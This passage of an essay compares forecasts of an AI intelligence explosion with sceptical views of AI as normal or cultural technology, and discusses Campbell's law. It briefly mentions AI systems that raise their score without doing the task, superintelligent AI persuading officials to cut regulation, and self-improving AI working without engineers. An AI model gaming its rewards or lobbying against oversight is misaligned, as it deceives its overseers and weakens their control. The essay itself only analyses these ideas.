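Alexander and his colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to begin between 2027 and 2035. They first object that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals spent years choosing sepsis software, but individual doctors started using ChatGPT on their own, often without asking the hospital. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people kept using it once it was back online.

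The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use chatbots. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered and what the question covered. Both sides also used sepsis software as an example of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the poor performance of Epic's model, and Alexander and his colleagues said there were "still no good" tools of that kind. The better results for Epic's second version and for Duke's Sepsis Watch have made that example out of date.

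Each side is right about a different kind of outcome. Economic growth depends on what most firms do, or on the slowest stage of production if that stage holds up the others, whereas a race between laboratories or armies depends on the fastest competitor. If 999 hospitals out of a thousand wait ten years to adopt AI, national health statistics will barely improve over that decade, but one laboratory that uses its own model tomorrow could change the course of AI research. Alexander and his colleagues therefore concentrate on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have skilled users and little regulation to slow them down. Alexander and his colleagues expect superintelligent systems to help remove the barriers elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

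They also question whether the limits on the speed of progress are fixed. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so they attribute the decades spent developing self-driving cars to how inefficiently current software learns from data. Software that learned as efficiently as people do would make faster progress possible. This is a good argument about driving, though the teenager also has sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving. It is weaker for medicine, because a five-year survival rate takes five years to observe even if a cleverer researcher needs fewer trials.

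Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, partly because nobody can rank species on one scale of intelligence. Alexander and his colleagues reply that size has no single scale either. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on the measure, but a jumbo jet is still larger than both. They add that their forecast involves very fast growth without a sudden jump, and compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

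Evidence could also refute their forecast. If AI came to lead 90 per cent of the research at a top laboratory and models improved no faster than before, that would seriously weaken the case for an intelligence explosion. It would also weaken the case if people still did most of the research in 2035.

The safety half of the argument depends on different facts. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but not their views on safety, including the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. Slow adoption on average gives little protection against misuse, because one reckless user may be enough to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor instead rely on resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout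 society, which they prefer to the single barrier of keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Their confidence that people can control AI is harder to share. In 2025 they wrote that control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but several companies have since struggled with it.

### AI as a cultural and social technology

The second general alternative to the singularity comes from Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with steam or electricity. It starts from the idea of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, that people can process only a limited amount of information, so large societies depend on arrangements that simplify it. A price summarizes what many producers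 and buyers know, and gross domestic product (GDP) summarizes a whole economy.

All such summaries leave something out. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks relied on a few key statistics to set policy before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis began. These omissions can also favour some people over others, as they did with the grain grades.

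The next premise is that a large model is another such summary, of the text and images people have put online. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues infer that such models are not intelligent agents and that making them larger will not make them agents. They allow that other kinds of AI might become agents one day, since human brains show that this is possible.

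This inference is the weakest part of their argument. A system could begin as a summary of human writing and then learn to act by trial and error, and developers now train models this way. Clark's list of achievements in Import AI includes new mathematical proofs that AI helped to write in 2025, and a new proof is hard to describe as a summary. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) develops the theory and gives agents a larger place in it. It distinguishes AI as a mirror, which shows researchers patterns in culture, from AI as an engine, which changes culture. It describes generative agents as a "partly alien" means of coordinating people that is likely to constrain cultural evolution in new ways.

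Farrell and Shalizi apply the theory to bureaucracy, where it is most persuasive. Officials carry out orders, but they also have to weigh aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. More intelligence may clarify such a choice but cannot remove it, because people who understand the facts equally well may still want different things. Enthusiasts for AGI often imagine a ministry as only a machine for carrying out orders, in which each layer of officials distorts the message. On that view, AI agents would carry out the minister's wishes exactly. The need to choose between aims is a serious problem for any forecast that superintelligence will replace politics. It is less of a problem for a ruler who wants a machine to enforce his own priorities and does not care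 whether they are right.

They also argue that statistical models trade worse performance in rare cases for good performance in common ones. A clerk who meets a strange application can use it to rethink what the rule is for, while a program may apply its old categories with misplaced confidence. The contrast is fair for a given model, but it doesn't show how large the problem will remain. A better model can improve on both common and rare cases, and clerks also make mistakes with unfamiliar applications.

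In 2010 Shalizi wrote that the singularity had already happened, and that people call it the industrial revolution. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes his checklist, which includes unpredictable exponential growth, a disorienting transformation of human life and the fusion of people with machines. It also includes inhuman intelligences, namely markets and bureaucracies, which process vast amounts of information and do not care about anyone. Shalizi thought this singularity was over by the end of 1918, but Farrell drops the date and treats AI as a later stage of the same process.

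Shalizi's version fits von Neumann's remark rather well, because human affairs as people knew them in 1750 did not continue. It also fits those of Vinge's four routes that keep people involved. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* points out that closer links between people and computers best describe what has happened since 1993, yet "singularity" now usually means machines that wake up by themselves. But Shalizi's version leaves out Good's loop. People used machine tools to make better machine tools throughout the nineteenth century, but engineers were involved at every step. If AI systems could make better AI systems without engineers, the industrial revolution would be a poor guide to what came next.

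The comparison with industrialisation is also awkward for strict advocates of specificity. Average income per person in the world has risen more than tenfold since 1820, even though Lancashire, Bengal and Japan industrialised, or lost industries, in such different ways that no history of one could replace a history of the others.

Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future or test their view against its rivals. They add that a complex description is always more likely to be accurate than a simple argument, though often much less useful. This is honest, but it makes their theory hard to refute. One piece of evidence against it would be a general-purpose model that was trained with hardly any human writing, as AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, and could still do most of what today's models do. AI would then be hard to describe as a summary of human culture.

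### Scepticism as a political tool

General claims about AI have political uses whether or not they are true. Farrell and Shalizi describe a conversation, soon after Donald Trump's second election victory, with someone close to Elon Musk's campaign to shrink the American government. When one of them asked whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security, the person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

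Doubt about superintelligence can be just as useful. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that companies might promote it to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He expected this to work well because the subject is uncertain and there are already plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest.

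By 2026, events had only partly followed this pattern, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of danger and asking for rules. But Baum's concern still applies to the ideas in dispute here. A company that opposes a general law on AI could quote anthropologists who say that every setting is different, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose drastic measures. Quoting Narayanan and Kapoor this way would be misleading, because they want governments to invest heavily in society's defences and warn that harsher measures may otherwise become unavoidable. The risk of being quoted this way doesn't make the sceptics wrong, but it is a reason for them to say which policies follow from their views and what would change their minds.

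Sceptics also help to decide what other scholars study. In her essay on the 4S website, Dawn Nafus, who used to work in an AI laboratory at Intel, counts 329 conference papers on AI, or 24 per cent of the 1,389 items on the programme. She attributes this partly to funders, governments and universities, which have decided that AI matters before anyone asks what it matters for. Even good criticism of AI then displaces research on other technologies. Whether a quarter is too much depends on how important AI turns out to be, which the papers are partly meant to establish.

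Nafus also worries, and this is harder to answer, that much of this work falls into a "muddled middle", too general to help anybody in a practical dispute and too thin in its ideas to interest people who do not already care about AI. Her counterexample is *The Body Multiple*, Annemarie Mol's study of how a Dutch hospital dealt with hardened arteries. Mol could not assume that her readers found arteries interesting, so she had to explain what they were a case of. Researchers who study AI can skip this step because their readers already think the subject is important.

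### Theories of the middle range

A researcher who can identify the general pattern that a case illustrates has the beginnings of a general theory. In the late 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton recommended "theories of the middle range", which lie between the small hypotheses of everyday research and a theory of society as a whole. One of his examples came from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War. Men in the air corps, where promotion was common, were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than men in the military police, where it was rare. People seem to judge their position by comparing themselves with those around them. This idea applies to many groups besides soldiers, but it does not explain everything about any of them.

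Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, asks for something similar when she urges social scientists to return to older theories of technology and social order, as well as studying AI systems directly. A good candidate is the mechanism that the psychologist Donald Campbell described in the 1970s. When people's rewards depend on a number, they tend to work on the number. It should operate wherever three conditions hold:

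- The number affects somebody's career or income.
- That person can change the number more easily than the thing it is meant to measure.
- The people who use the number cannot easily check it.

Farrell and Shalizi describe how China's central government judged provincial officials partly by GDP, and how the officials learned to manipulate the figures. They expect the manipulation to continue if Beijing switches to reports written by language models, because local officials can doctor the documents that the models read. Researchers could look for the same behavior at the software company that told its engineers to double their merged changes, by checking whether the engineers began to split one change into several.

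The mechanism doesn't require people, since AI systems that learn from scores also find ways to raise the score without doing the task. A theory like this could therefore remain useful in a laboratory where machines did most of the work. That setting matters most to Good's argument and is the hardest for outsiders to enter.

The bottleneck that economists found among programmers is another mechanism that could directly affect an intelligence explosion. If faster coding leaves AI researchers waiting for experiments, the feedback loop slows down, unless AI shortens the experiments too. A mechanism identifies what to measure, but somebody still has to measure it inside an AI company. Theories of this kind cannot predict when a singularity will happen or rule one out.

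They also have a characteristic weakness. The philosopher Jon Elster noticed that mechanisms often come in opposite pairs, so a threat may make people either submit or rebel. Jedlička's list has this problem because it includes both attachment to machines and resistance to them. A theory becomes testable only when it specifies which outcome to expect and when. If researchers found many workplaces where all three of Campbell's conditions held, but people tampered with the numbers in only half of them, the middle course would have failed there and researchers would have only the individual cases.
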